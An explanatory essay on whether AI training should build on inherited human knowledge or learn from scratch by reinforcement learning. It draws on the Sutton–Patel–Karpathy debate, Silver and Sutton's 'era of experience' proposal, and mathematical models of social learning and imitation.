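# Cultural accumulation and reinforcement learning from scratch: how knowledge is acquired and what that implies for training AI

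## The two models of learning and the dispute over AI training

Cultural accumulation is the growth of knowledge and skill over generations. Each learner inherits what earlier people found out, sometimes improves on it, and passes it on. Researchers call the result cumulative culture. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training machines in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. RL "from scratch" begins with random settings and no human examples, although people still build the environment, define the reward and design the program. Although one is a theory about people and the other a computing technique, they suggest opposite answers to whether an AI system should start from what people already know or find things out for itself.

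Developers currently combine the two approaches. They first train a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, to predict a vast body of mostly human text, and then apply RL. Richard Sutton, a founder of RL and a Turing Award winner, thinks that predicting text is the wrong place to start. Others think that training on human text is a crude version of the cultural accumulation that made people successful. The dispute is therefore also about how children and animals learn.

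### Learning to hunt a seal

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview he published in September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel borrowed an example from Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how culture evolves. Patel said that to live off seals in the Arctic, a hunter must make bait, find the seal, kill it, and process the meat so that it isn't poisonous. Each stage has many steps, and he argued that no individual could reason out the whole procedure.

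An apprentice can learn a method by copying her elders, without having to discover it herself, and can use it before she understands why it works. She may later change a step, and if the change helps, her own apprentices can copy it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a seal hunt has ten steps, each with five possible methods, only one of which works. A lone learner who finds out only at the end whether she has a safe meal must search for one sequence among 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. An apprentice who copies each step correctly 95% of the time would get the whole hunt right on about 60% of her attempts. But if the lone learner can tell after each step whether it worked, she needs at most fifty tries. The difficulty of learning alone therefore depends heavily on how soon mistakes become apparent, which varies within a seal hunt. An empty trap is obvious the same day, while badly processed meat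 may look fine until people fall ill.

The arithmetic leaves out the work of finding the apprentice's ten steps in the first place. Patel allowed for this, saying that people had collectively worked out how to catch and eat seals through a long cultural process that he was willing to compare with RL. Both models therefore include trial and error, and the disagreement is over whether each learner must repeat it.

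### Imitation, instruction and self-discovery

Social learning is any learning that other people influence, whether the learner watches them, listens to them or reads what they wrote. It includes imitation and instruction, and its counterpart is self-discovery. Each has only a rough equivalent in machine learning.

Imitation means learning by reproducing someone else's actions or words. The closest machine method is behavioural cloning. Engineers record demonstrations, which are sequences of situations and the actions someone took in them. They then train a policy, the rule a learner uses to choose an action in each situation, to predict the recorded actions. Pretraining, the first stage in making a language model, has the same form. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This stage produces a base model.

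Language-model training differs from human imitation in what the learner gets to see. A language model receives the exact token it should have produced, whereas an apprentice sees her elder's hands and must find the muscle movements herself. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton gave the example of a pupil learning that the capital of France is Paris, who hears the word but is not shown how to move her tongue. Javed, his former student, added that if he made exactly Sutton's movements with his own mouth, a different sound would come out. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, similarly notes in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that animals watch demonstrations but nobody operates their limbs for them. He suggests that the nearest machine equivalent to human imitation would be to show a model a worked solution, let it attempt the problem, and reward it for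 a correct answer, which is a form of RL. Text differs further from a demonstration because a written account of a seal hunt records the writer's choice of words but not the hunter's movements.

Instruction means learning from someone who explains, corrects or selects examples in order to teach. Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on chosen example answers, is close to instruction when those answers include a teacher's corrections. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs or probabilities of another, is also close. But an elder who sees an apprentice fumble a knot changes the lesson, while a fixed set of answers does not adapt to the model's mistakes. Distillation can transmit a teacher's full set of probabilities over every possible next token, which is more detail than any human teacher could convey, but it need not include any explanation.

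Self-discovery means learning from the consequences of one's own actions, and its counterpart in AI training is RL. The analogy is loose mainly because animals don't start with random settings and engineers don't give infants a score. Sutton himself stresses that an animal learns from everything it senses, not just from reward. Learning from experience can also involve others. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) remarks in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that people are part of what it experiences.

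### Sutton's objection to language models

Sutton starts from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Without a goal, no action is better or worse than another. Patel proposed that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton did not count this as a goal, because such predictions do not change the world.

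Sutton argues that because a language model has no goal, it also has no ground truth, meaning a fact against which a learner can check itself. An RL agent can compare its expectations with the reward it gets, and a world model's forecast can be checked against what happens. In conversation, he argues, a language model gets no signal about what it should have said. Its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, stay fixed whatever the user replies. It can predict what a person would say, but Sutton distinguishes this sharply from predicting what will happen. He therefore rejects the common view that pretraining provides a prior, a starting belief for experience to correct, because he says a prior has to be about something the learner can turn out to be wrong about.

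This complaint is fair when applied to a base model. It is weaker against models that developers have gone on to train by RL on a verifiable reward, which is computed by an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton granted that a system searching for a proof has a goal, but replied that mathematics is more like planning with known rules, whereas an agent in the physical world must learn what its actions lead to. He may well be right, but this claim is narrower than his original one, because it accepts that language models can acquire goals, at least where the rules are known in advance.

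The rest of Sutton's argument is about how animals, including humans, learn. He says that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them target movements to copy. He also says that psychologists recognise prediction and trial-and-error control as basic processes, but not imitation. He considers school a late and unusual exception, and thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Experiments on infants and animals can test the claim about imitation, but the claim about squirrels is harder to test because it depends on what one wants to explain. Patel wanted to explain what lets people reach the moon, while Sutton thought that what people share with other animals deserves more attention.

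Sutton and Patel hardly disagreed about the seal hunt itself. Sutton said he thought about it the same way Patel did, then called the copying "a small thing on top" of trial-and-error and prediction learning. They disagree about how small a part copying plays.

### *The Bitter Lesson*, read two ways

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the essay behind the interview, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation outperform others by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build their own knowledge of a subject into a system get better results at first but fall behind in the long run. Language model developers embraced the essay. According to Karpathy, they routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled" and assume that their own models are.

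Sutton himself is less sure than those who cite him. In the Sequoia Capital conversation, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They support it because they let developers use enormous amounts of computation to build more capable systems. They also illustrate its warning because they depend on human text, and the internet, unlike the world, is finite. That warning is still a forecast, and Sutton told Patel that the essay is an empirical observation about one period of history, which need not hold for the next seventy years.

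He also conceded in 2026 that prior knowledge can help and need not, in principle, conflict with learning. In practice, he said, the two have conflicted because people attached to existing human knowledge wanted it to prevail and played down learning. He had told Patel much the same, and had admitted that his explanation, a psychological lock-in among researchers, was speculation. This argument against starting from human text rests on how researchers have behaved. It gives a laboratory reason to worry that its own researchers will neglect learning, but it does not show that a pretrained model cannot go on to learn from experience.

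### Patel's reply

After thinking the conversation over, Patel responded at more length in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He mainly argues that imitation and RL lie on a continuum. He describes pretraining as RL with one-token episodes, in which the model guesses the next token and receives a reward based on how well it predicted the real one.

Pretraining and RL on single-token guesses move the weights in the same direction on average, as Patel's comparison requires, but by different amounts. Let π(a*|s) be the probability that the model gives to the human writer's token a* after the text s. Pretraining adjusts the weights along ∇log π(a*|s), the direction that most quickly raises the logarithm of that probability. If the model instead guesses the token and receives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is π(a*|s), and RL on average moves the weights along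 π(a*|s)∇log π(a*|s). RL therefore multiplies the pretraining step by the probability that the model already gives to the right token. For an untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that probability is about 1 in 50,000, so RL would need about 50,000 guesses to get its first reward, whereas pretraining supplies the right token every time. The algebra doesn't address Sutton's point that in a one-token episode the guess has no effect on what comes next.

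The same multiplication supports Patel's more important argument, that RL needs pretraining to get started, because RL can strengthen only the successes a learner happens to produce. He says no one could have used RL to train a model from scratch to win gold at the Olympiad or write whole working applications; the model first needed a reasonable prior from human data. In the invented seal hunt, a learner whose prior picks the right method half the time at each of the ten steps completes the hunt about once in 1,024 attempts, while one that picks at random completes it about once in 9.8 million. Even a poor prior can therefore make successes frequent enough for RL to strengthen. The probability that a starting model already gives to good answers is called coverage.

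In a later interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy recalled an early OpenAI project called Universe, for which he tried to train an agent to operate web pages by keyboard and mouse. Rewards were too rare, and the agent learned nothing useful. Developers now build such agents on top of language models. One failed project is weak evidence about what is impossible, especially since computers were slower then, but it failed in the way one would expect from the arithmetic.

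Patel also compares human data to fossil fuel, an image he takes from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. He argues that coal and oil will run out, but that no civilisation could have gone from water wheels to solar panels without them. David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who helped to build the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, has used the same image to recommend the opposite course. In remarks to WIRED, which Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* carried in 2026, he compared human data to fossil fuel and a system that learns for itself to a renewable source. Both men think that human data will not last. Patel adds that human data need not do harm, since AlphaGo, which began from human games, was already superhuman at Go, even though AlphaZero, which saw none, surpassed it.

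He concedes that today's models do not learn while people use them and that they need the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. He also concedes that they may learn only about as much from an RL episode of tens of thousands of tokens as from a single yes or no. If language models reach human-level intelligence first, he expects the systems they then build to follow Sutton's design.

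### Karpathy's comparison with evolution

Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals do almost no supervised learning, but disagrees about what follows. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could not do if it twitched its muscles at random, as an untrained RL policy would. In his view, much of what looks like learning in animals is the maturing of a brain that evolution has already set up. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on internet data, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He sees pretraining as a practical solution to the cold-start problem, because it gives billions of parameters sensible values before RL begins. He doesn't think AlphaZero proves that this step is unnecessary, since Go is a simple, closed world. He attaches "double digit percent uncertainty" to his conclusions.

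Patel objected that a genome is far too small to store the strengths of a brain's connections. He put its size at three gigabytes, but three billion letters at two bits each come to less than one, which strengthens his argument. He concluded that evolution must pass on an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining passes on knowledge itself. Karpathy accepted the distinction but answered that pretraining does both, because a model picks up facts from the internet as well as general procedures, such as the ability to learn from examples in its prompt. He would keep the procedures and discard many of the facts, which he suspects make models rely too much on what is already online. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, disagreed with both of them. He argued that evolution does provide a great deal of knowledge, or the seeds of it, in remarkably few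 bits, and that general ability is hard to separate from knowing things.

The zebra example supports Mowshowitz's position, at least for running. But no genome contains instructions for hunting seals or proving theorems, and internet text contains plenty of both. Much of what a language model learns from its training data is knowledge that people pass on to one another through culture. Karpathy's comparison works well for the role of pretraining, which is to come before RL and make it possible, but less well for the content that the model learns.

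### The programme of experience

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton proposed an alternative. They describe an era of simulation, in which RL agents mastered games with exact rules and scores, followed by an era of human data, in which language models gained breadth but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. In the era of experience, which they believe is beginning, agents will learn mostly from data they generate by acting. One reason they give is that useful human data is running out and that progress from it alone was already slowing, a claim for which they cite no measurements. The other is that new theorems and technologies lie outside the human record, however large it grows. That is true, but every human discoverer also started from the record, so this is more an argument against training only on human data than against starting with it.

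The programme has four parts:

- **Streams.** An agent carries what it has learned across months or years, where a chatbot typically starts afresh with each conversation. A health assistant, for example, might follow a user's sleep and activity over many months.
- **Actions and observations.** The agent runs code, operates instruments or controls a robotic arm, and sees the results.
- **Grounded rewards.** The reward comes from consequences. An expert who approves a cake recipe on paper is judging in advance; a person who eats the cake and reports on it is part of the agent's environment.
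- **Planning.** The agent learns a world model, which predicts what its actions will lead to, and uses it to choose among them, perhaps with forms of reasoning unlike human language.

The cake example illustrates the central argument, that human judgement can limit what an agent learns. An agent rewarded according to an expert's opinion of its proposals cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Rewarding measured results removes that limit, but somebody must still decide which results to measure. Silver and Sutton propose setting the reward at two levels. If a user asked to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and the user's satisfaction would then adjust the combination over time. A small amount of human data would thus guide a large amount of independent learning. They also discuss the risks and possible safety benefits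 of such agents.

Their leading example, AlphaProof, learned from both human work and its own experience. This Google DeepMind program, which reached medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, and its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more.

Sutton and Javed also appeal to what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains so many other agents. Any agent's picture of the world must therefore be a severe approximation, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. A new employee, for example, has to learn the habits of particular clients, which no training set could have contained. In the Sequoia Capital conversation, Sutton and Javed used the hypothesis to argue against synthetic data,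 which developers generate by program to supplement human text. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echo, as a bat does, and said that human experts would have to understand the task before anyone could simulate the right data. When one of the interviewers, Sonya Huang, raised self-driving cars that learn largely in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build and repair the simulator.

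The hypothesis strongly supports learning that never stops, but it implies little about where learning should begin. Javed came close to acknowledging this when he said that people can pretrain a model as much as they like, and that the big disagreement is over freezing it afterwards.

### Two laboratories

Silver and Sutton have each helped found a company based on these ideas. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, was registered in London in November 2025 and aims to create an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* later reported that the venture firm Sequoia Capital was leading an investment of about $1 billion, with talks still under way. In June 2026, the company chose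 Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) put the company's value in September at $5 billion and reported that it had appointed six "cofounders". None of the six had founded the company, according to *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026).

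Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, is meant to stay small and to start with a handful of people. Its most immediate problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge when it trains on something new. Sutton proposes to give every weight its own learned rate of change, so that most weights barely move, and to keep adding new random units, which training then tests. The second idea comes from continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues had published in *Nature* a couple of years earlier. He and Javed described the company's plans for the next few years but reported no results. Their long-range target is a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, which Javed said is impossible with current technology. Sutton also mentioned on air that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing in the company.

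Funding and appointments reflect investors' confidence. Testing the method would require comparing a system trained mainly on its own experience with one that began from human text, on tasks less clearly defined than Go.

### What evidence could settle

Three questions in this exchange can be investigated with evidence. One is whether human success depends on culturally inherited knowledge, or whether copying is a small addition to abilities that people share with squirrels. Field records, experiments, and mathematical models of when copying is beneficial all bear directly on this question.

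Another question is whether machines need inherited human knowledge. AlphaZero learned Go without it, so not every task requires it. The need may depend on how closed the task is and, as the seal hunt illustrates, on how often an untrained learner succeeds by chance.

The last question is whether inherited human knowledge limits the machines that learn from it. A system could need human data to get started and still be unable to progress beyond it, so proof that pretraining helps would not by itself refute Silver and Sutton.

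## Mathematical models of copying and discovery in populations

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that a population with many copiers does not necessarily do better than one in which everybody learns alone, even though copying spares an apprentice the work of figuring out how to hunt seals for herself. His argument, now known as Rogers' paradox, concerns an imaginary species, the snerdwump. Much of the later theory is an attempt to identify what people have that snerdwumps lack.

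### Rogers' paradox

Some snerdwumps are discoverers. They always find out which behaviour suits the present environment, but the search itself reduces their fitness. The rest are copiers, who adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. Copying itself does not reduce their fitness. Natural selection makes whichever type has higher fitness more common.

Suppose that the right behaviour pays 10 and a wrong one pays 0, that discovery costs 3, and that in each generation there is a probability of 0.1 that the environment changes and makes all existing behaviour wrong. (Rogers let a change leave old behaviour right half the time and made wrong behaviour harmful, which leads to the same equation.)

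A discoverer always earns 10 − 3 = 7. What a copier earns depends on whom she copies. Let p be the share of copiers in the population and q the average probability that a copier behaves correctly. Her behaviour is right only if the environment has stayed the same since the last generation and the individual she copied was right. That individual was either a discoverer, who was certainly right, or another copier, who was right with probability q. So

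q = 0.9[(1 − p) + pq], which gives q = 0.9(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p).

| Share of copiers | A copier earns | A discoverer earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 9.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 8.7 | 7 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 7 | 7.6 |
| 74% | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 7 | 5.0 |

Copiers do well when they are rare because nearly everyone they copy has just examined the environment. As copiers spread, they increasingly copy one another, and their information gets older. Selection favours them until they earn only as much as discoverers, which happens when 10q = 7. This gives p = 20/27, or about 74%, and the population then averages 7, the same as it would with no copiers. The population would do best with about half its members copying, but at that point a copier still earns more than a discoverer, so copying continues to spread until the gain is gone.

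The population also ends up knowing less. About 22% of its members now behave wrongly, compared with none when everyone was a discoverer. The reduced effort spent on discovery exactly offsets the losses from these mistakes.

The result is stranger for a skill that is hard to discover, like the seal hunt. If the model's penalty for discovery is 9 instead of 3, copiers spread to about 99% of the population, and only 11% of the population gets the behaviour right. Copying should be most useful for such a skill, but the model predicts that most people would be unable to hunt. Rogers thought human culture obviously helps people survive, so he concluded that his model must be missing whatever makes it helpful.

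He listed four things the model omits: successful individuals being more likely than others to be copied, copiers preferring useful behaviour, individuals improving what they have copied, and individuals deciding whether to copy by judging how good the available information is. Given these omissions, the paradox requires only that discoverers do equally well however many copiers there are, and that copiers do better than discoverers when copiers are rare and worse when they are common.

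### Copying first, then checking

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who pioneered mathematical models of culture, replied to Rogers in 1995. According to *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*, they argued that his result is no paradox if copying only spares the copier the effort of learning. Copying can raise average success if it also makes individual learning easier or more accurate. One way to get this benefit is for the same individual to both copy and learn alone. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) gave its name to this strategy, in which an individual copies first and tries discovery only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory.

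Suppose every member of the example population does this, and that a perfect check of the copied behaviour costs k. Everyone in the last generation ended up right, so a copy fails only when the environment has changed, one time in ten. Each learner therefore earns

10 − k − (0.1 × 3) = 9.7 − k,

which beats 7 as long as k is below 2.7. Discovery now costs an average of 0.3 per head instead of 3. Information no longer decays, because anyone who inherits a wrong behaviour replaces it before the next generation can copy it.

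k has to be lower still if individuals can skip the check. A pure copier among critical learners is right nine times in ten and earns 9, so skipping the check is better once k exceeds 0.7, which is the probability that a copy is wrong (0.1) multiplied by the 7 that a learner gains by replacing it. If k is 1, pure copiers spread until they make up a third of the population, and everyone earns about 8.6. Above 2.1, critical learners disappear and the population returns to Rogers' mixture, earning 7. A check with a k of 2.5 would make everyone better off if everyone used it, but selection would eliminate those who did.

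Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning always beats pure copying, as it does here when checking carries no penalty. In their model, it also resists invasion by other strategies unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying carries a much larger penalty than discovery. The success rate of individual learning made little difference.

Even if the check misses half of all wrong copies at random, 91% of the population still ends up right, with an average payoff of 8.8 − k, because an error missed in one generation is checked again in the next. But an error that the check always accepts can persist indefinitely. A verifiable reward, such as a passed test, is an easy check of this kind and has the same weakness.

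If Sutton is right that language models have no ground truth, they are pure copiers. Under this model, the remedy is to add a way to check what they copy, and a learner that stopped copying altogether would do worse. This assumes that when copying fails, the learner can discover a solution with reasonable effort, which may not be true of proving a new theorem or hunting seals.

### The social learning strategies tournament

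Algebra of this kind can compare only a few simple strategies, so Luke Rendell and colleagues invited people to submit computer strategies for deciding when to copy, with a prize of €10,000. They reported the results in *Why Copy Others?* (2010).

The simulated agents faced 100 possible behaviours, each with its own payoff, and the payoffs changed over time. In each round, an agent chose one of three moves:

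- **Innovate:** learn a new behaviour at random, along with its payoff.
- **Observe:** see a behaviour that another agent is using, with an estimate of its payoff that may be wrong.
- **Exploit:** use a behaviour it already knows and collect the payoff.

Only exploiting earned anything, so every round spent learning was a round without income. Strategies that earned more left more descendants.

The winner, discountmachine, came from Dan Cownden and Tim Lillicrap. It learned almost entirely by observing, and it gave less weight to older information. Suppose that an agent saw a behaviour pay 20 ten rounds ago, that behaviours pay 5 on average, and that each payoff has a 5% chance of changing in a round. The probability that the payoff has not changed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the agent should expect about 14 and prefer a behaviour that it has just seen pay 15.

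Copying did so well because agents generally used the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw behaviours that other agents had already selected. Suppose the 100 behaviours have payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Innovating yields a behaviour with a payoff of 50.5 on average. An agent that has tried five behaviours and uses the best of them gets about 84, and anyone who observes it learns that behaviour in a single round. Innovating also took one round, so the advantage of copying came from the quality of the behaviours observed, which is one of the things that Rogers had left out.

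The tournament's result depends on demonstrators performing the best behaviour they know. If they acted at random, observing would be no better than innovating, and it would give less reliable estimates of payoffs. Only some human text meets this condition. Mathematicians publish the proofs that worked and discard most of the failures, but the internet also contains much advice that nobody has tried. The result should therefore apply better to training on text from fields where writers filter their work heavily before publishing.

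A later tournament-style study, *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, added a fourth move that let agents improve a behaviour they already knew. It found that collective improvement favours blind copying and excessive credulity over critical learning. This is probably because once many agents have refined a behaviour, a newcomer is unlikely to find anything better, so time spent on her own alternatives is mostly wasted.

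### How knowledge comes to exceed what one person could discover

In Rogers' model and the example of critical learning, nobody knows anything that a single individual could not have found out. Cumulative culture requires more, and *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) explains the difference with stone tools. Suppose an early hominid learns to strike flakes, and companions who spend time near the same stones each work out how to do it too. Flaking persists in the group, but if one of them finds a better stroke, it is lost when she dies, because the others learned from the stones and not from her. If the young can instead copy what they see her do, they begin with the better stroke and may improve it further.

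Their model of gradual improvement has each learner move a small fraction of the way from her starting point towards the best possible behaviour. If that fraction is a tenth, someone who starts from scratch closes 10% of the gap. If each generation starts where the last one stopped, the remaining gap after t generations is 0.9ᵗ of the original, so the population closes 90% of it in 22 generations, even though nobody has become better at discovery. This only works if the environment stays the same for long enough and learners can tell which direction is an improvement.

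Boyd and Richerson also asked how the ability to imitate could evolve if it imposes a fixed burden, such as extra brain tissue. In a simpler version of their model, an individual either has a skill or lacks it. Suppose the skill is worth 10, a lone learner acquires it with probability 0.1, copying takes as much effort as discovery, and the environment again changes in one generation out of ten. Each imitator observes one elder and tries to discover the skill alone if the elder lacks it.

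When imitators are rare, only 10% of elders have the skill. By Boyd and Richerson's formula, the ability to imitate is then worth 0.81. When everyone imitates, successes build up until an average of 53% of the population has the skill, and the ability is worth about 4.3. An ability that carried a penalty of 2 could therefore persist once it was common but could not spread from a few individuals. Boyd and Richerson suggest that this barrier explains why cumulative culture is rare, and that our ancestors may have crossed it with an ability that first evolved for something else, such as predicting what others would do. AI developers don't face this barrier, because their models learn from skills that humans have already accumulated.

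### Population size and the loss of skill

A population can also lose knowledge it has accumulated. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) modelled how this might happen in a small group, to try to explain why Tasmanian societies lost valuable technologies over some 8,000 years. Archaeologists dispute his explanation.

In his model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than she does. The most likely result for a learner is a skill level α below hers, and β measures how widely results spread around that level. They follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail, so an occasional learner surpasses the expert through a lucky mistake or a good idea. That learner then becomes the next generation's model. The average skill level z̄ changes in each generation by

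Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The first term is the typical loss in copying. The second is how far the best of N learners can expect to come out above the typical one. It grows with the logarithm of N because a larger group has more chances of an exceptional result. Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, at a critical size of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α is 30 and β is 5, the critical size is e^5.423, or about 227 people. A larger group improves from one generation to the next, and a smaller one declines. Only about one learner in 400 surpasses the expert, so in a group of 227, nobody does in more than half of all generations. The gains in the other generations make up for the losses in these.

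The critical size is very sensitive to how hard the skill is to copy. Increasing α from 30 to 35 raises it from 227 people to 616. A group could therefore lose its most difficult techniques while keeping the simple ones. *Model 9*, an online tutorial on the model, uses α = 30 and β = 15 as an illustration, and with those values five people are enough.

The critical size is even more sensitive to the shape of the distribution of learners' results. If the results follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same average loss and standard deviation as in the example of 227 people, exceptional learners are much rarer and the critical size rises to roughly 50,000. Larger groups still do better, but no particular number is very reliable until someone has measured how often apprentices surpass their teachers, and by how much.

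Henrich also assumes that every learner has access to the best performer and can identify her without effort or error. If learners copied someone at random, exceptional individuals would have no special influence, and average skill would fall by the average copying loss in every generation, however large the group.

### Copying fidelity

A population can also protect its knowledge by copying more accurately. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated groups that could invent, modify, combine or lose traits. Fidelity, or how accurately traits pass to new learners, mattered most to whether culture built up. Combination mattered less, modification less still, and completely new invention appeared unimportant.

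Simple arithmetic suggests why accurate copying matters. Suppose that each generation, a group invents one trait and loses each existing trait with probability 0.05. Its stock settles at 20 traits, where losses equal inventions. If the probability of loss falls to 0.01, the stock settles at 100, which raises the number of possible pairs to combine from 190 to 4,950. Without better copying, the group would have to invent five traits per generation to reach 100.

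A culture still needs invention to supply the original traits. The finding also depends on combinations of traits being useful. Without combination or modification, perfect copying would preserve the existing traits but add no new ones.

Some models produce a fidelity threshold for social learning. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that already relied widely on social learning developed large brains and kept learning socially under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 85%. When the simulations began with individuals who mostly learned alone, the threshold rose to nearly 100%. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions disfavored social learning and may exaggerate both figures. The higher threshold still fits Boyd and Richerson's barrier, because imitation is less useful when others have little knowledge to copy.

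### The rising cost of learning what has accumulated

These models don't account for the time that learning takes. Each newborn starts with none of her culture's knowledge, so the more there is, the more she must learn before she can add to it. In 2011 Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, built a model in which culture takes more resources to acquire as it grows more complex. He found that complexity reached a ceiling at which learners had no resources left for innovation.

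*Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan, 2024) uses a related model in which each person has 1,000 units of effort to use over a lifetime. Traits come in levels, and nobody can acquire a level without having the one below it. Copying a level takes 5 units, while an attempt to invent one takes 10 and fails about half the time.

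Someone who inherits a culture of 100 levels uses 500 of her 1,000 units to catch up, which leaves enough for 50 attempts at invention and yields about 25 new levels. If the culture has 180 levels, she has 100 units left, enough for ten attempts and about five new levels. At 200 levels, copying uses all 1,000 units. Accordingly, average payoff in the simulations rose and then levelled off. The maximum increased with the logarithm of population size, so larger populations still levelled off, but at a higher payoff.

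The ceiling assumes that learners have a fixed amount of time and that copying each level takes a fixed amount of it, but people have changed both. They can spend longer in education, or specialise so that nobody has to learn everything. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists other ways of keeping up, including simpler steps, rules of thumb that compress information, general principles from which learners can work out the details, and teaching. In the example, halving the time needed to copy each level would raise the maximum from 200 levels to 400. Teaching can therefore be worth the effort even if it passes on only what a patient imitator could have picked up.

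A developer can copy a trained network's weights exactly and almost for free, so the network's successors can begin with everything it learned. A laboratory that starts a new model from random weights must repeat all of that learning, but this takes computation, which the laboratory can buy more of, rather than years of a human life.

Czaplicka and colleagues also gave their simulated people an algorithm that had access to every trait anyone had invented and recommended the best one at the next level, for 1 unit of effort instead of 5. They intended it as an idealised version of systems like search engines and language models. The more people relied on the algorithm, the more levels they reached. Average payoff, however, was highest when they combined it with copying from their neighbours, with each person having only about one neighbour and using the algorithm about 70% of the time. Sparse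 networks also produced far more distinct inventions, which gave the algorithm more to choose from. The algorithm never made a mistake, so bad recommendations cannot explain why relying on it entirely led to a lower payoff.

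## Mathematical results on machines that learn from examples or from reward

Rogers's model assigned a fixed penalty to discovery, and in Rendell's tournament discovery always took one round. For a machine that learns from reward, the amount of trial and error needed varies enormously, depending on how often the machine succeeds before it has learned anything. Examples from a demonstrator can spare it this search, but when a machine learns from examples, small mistakes can build up over a long task.

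### A lock with ten steps

Suppose a combination lock has ten steps with four options at each, and it opens only if all ten choices are right, with no sign otherwise of how many were. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so a learner that guesses at random needs about 1.05 million attempts on average. Keeping a list of failed combinations would halve that. Researchers call a reward sparse when it comes this rarely.

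Now suppose the learner has a prior that gives the right option a probability of 0.9 at every step. Each attempt opens the lock with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the learner needs about 3 attempts on average. On a lock with 100 steps, it needs about 38,000 with the same prior. A computer could manage that, whereas random guessing would take about 10⁶⁰ attempts.

A prior that is good on average can still greatly increase the number of attempts a learner needs if it gives the right option a very low probability at one step. If the learner gives the right option a probability of 0.9 at nine of the ten steps but 0.001 at the other, it needs about 2,600 attempts. If it guessed at random at that step, it would need about 10.

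A learner that has seen one demonstration can open the lock on its first try. If the owner has since reset every step, the demonstration doesn't help. If she has changed only one step, a pure copier fails every time, but a learner that varies the demonstration one step at a time has at most 30 alternatives to try. Critical social learners have this advantage over pure copiers.

A demonstration can help even if it doesn't show the actions. Suppose an apprentice can see how the lock looks after each of her elder's steps, but not how he moves his fingers. She can compare her lock with his after every step. If she can undo a wrong move, she can try the options until her lock looks like his, which takes at most 40 tries.

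Sutton's solution to distant rewards is temporal-difference learning, in which the learner continually predicts the outcome. As he explained to Patel, a chess player who captures a piece becomes more confident of winning, and the increase in confidence immediately reinforces the capture. This works in chess because even a beginner wins some games against other beginners and can learn which positions tend to lead to wins. With the lock, the learner has nothing to learn from until the lock opens for the first time.

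### How small errors compound

A policy trained by behavioural cloning that errs on 1% of steps completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). On the lock, any error means failure. In a task like driving, what happens after the error matters more. A good driver's demonstrations show a car in the middle of its lane, so a clone that drifts onto the verge is in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, and is more likely to make another mistake.

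Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a task and ε the clone's error rate in the situations the expert encounters. If the penalty for each step is at most 1, the clone's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because the clone can make its first error at any of the T steps, and that error can spoil up to T steps.

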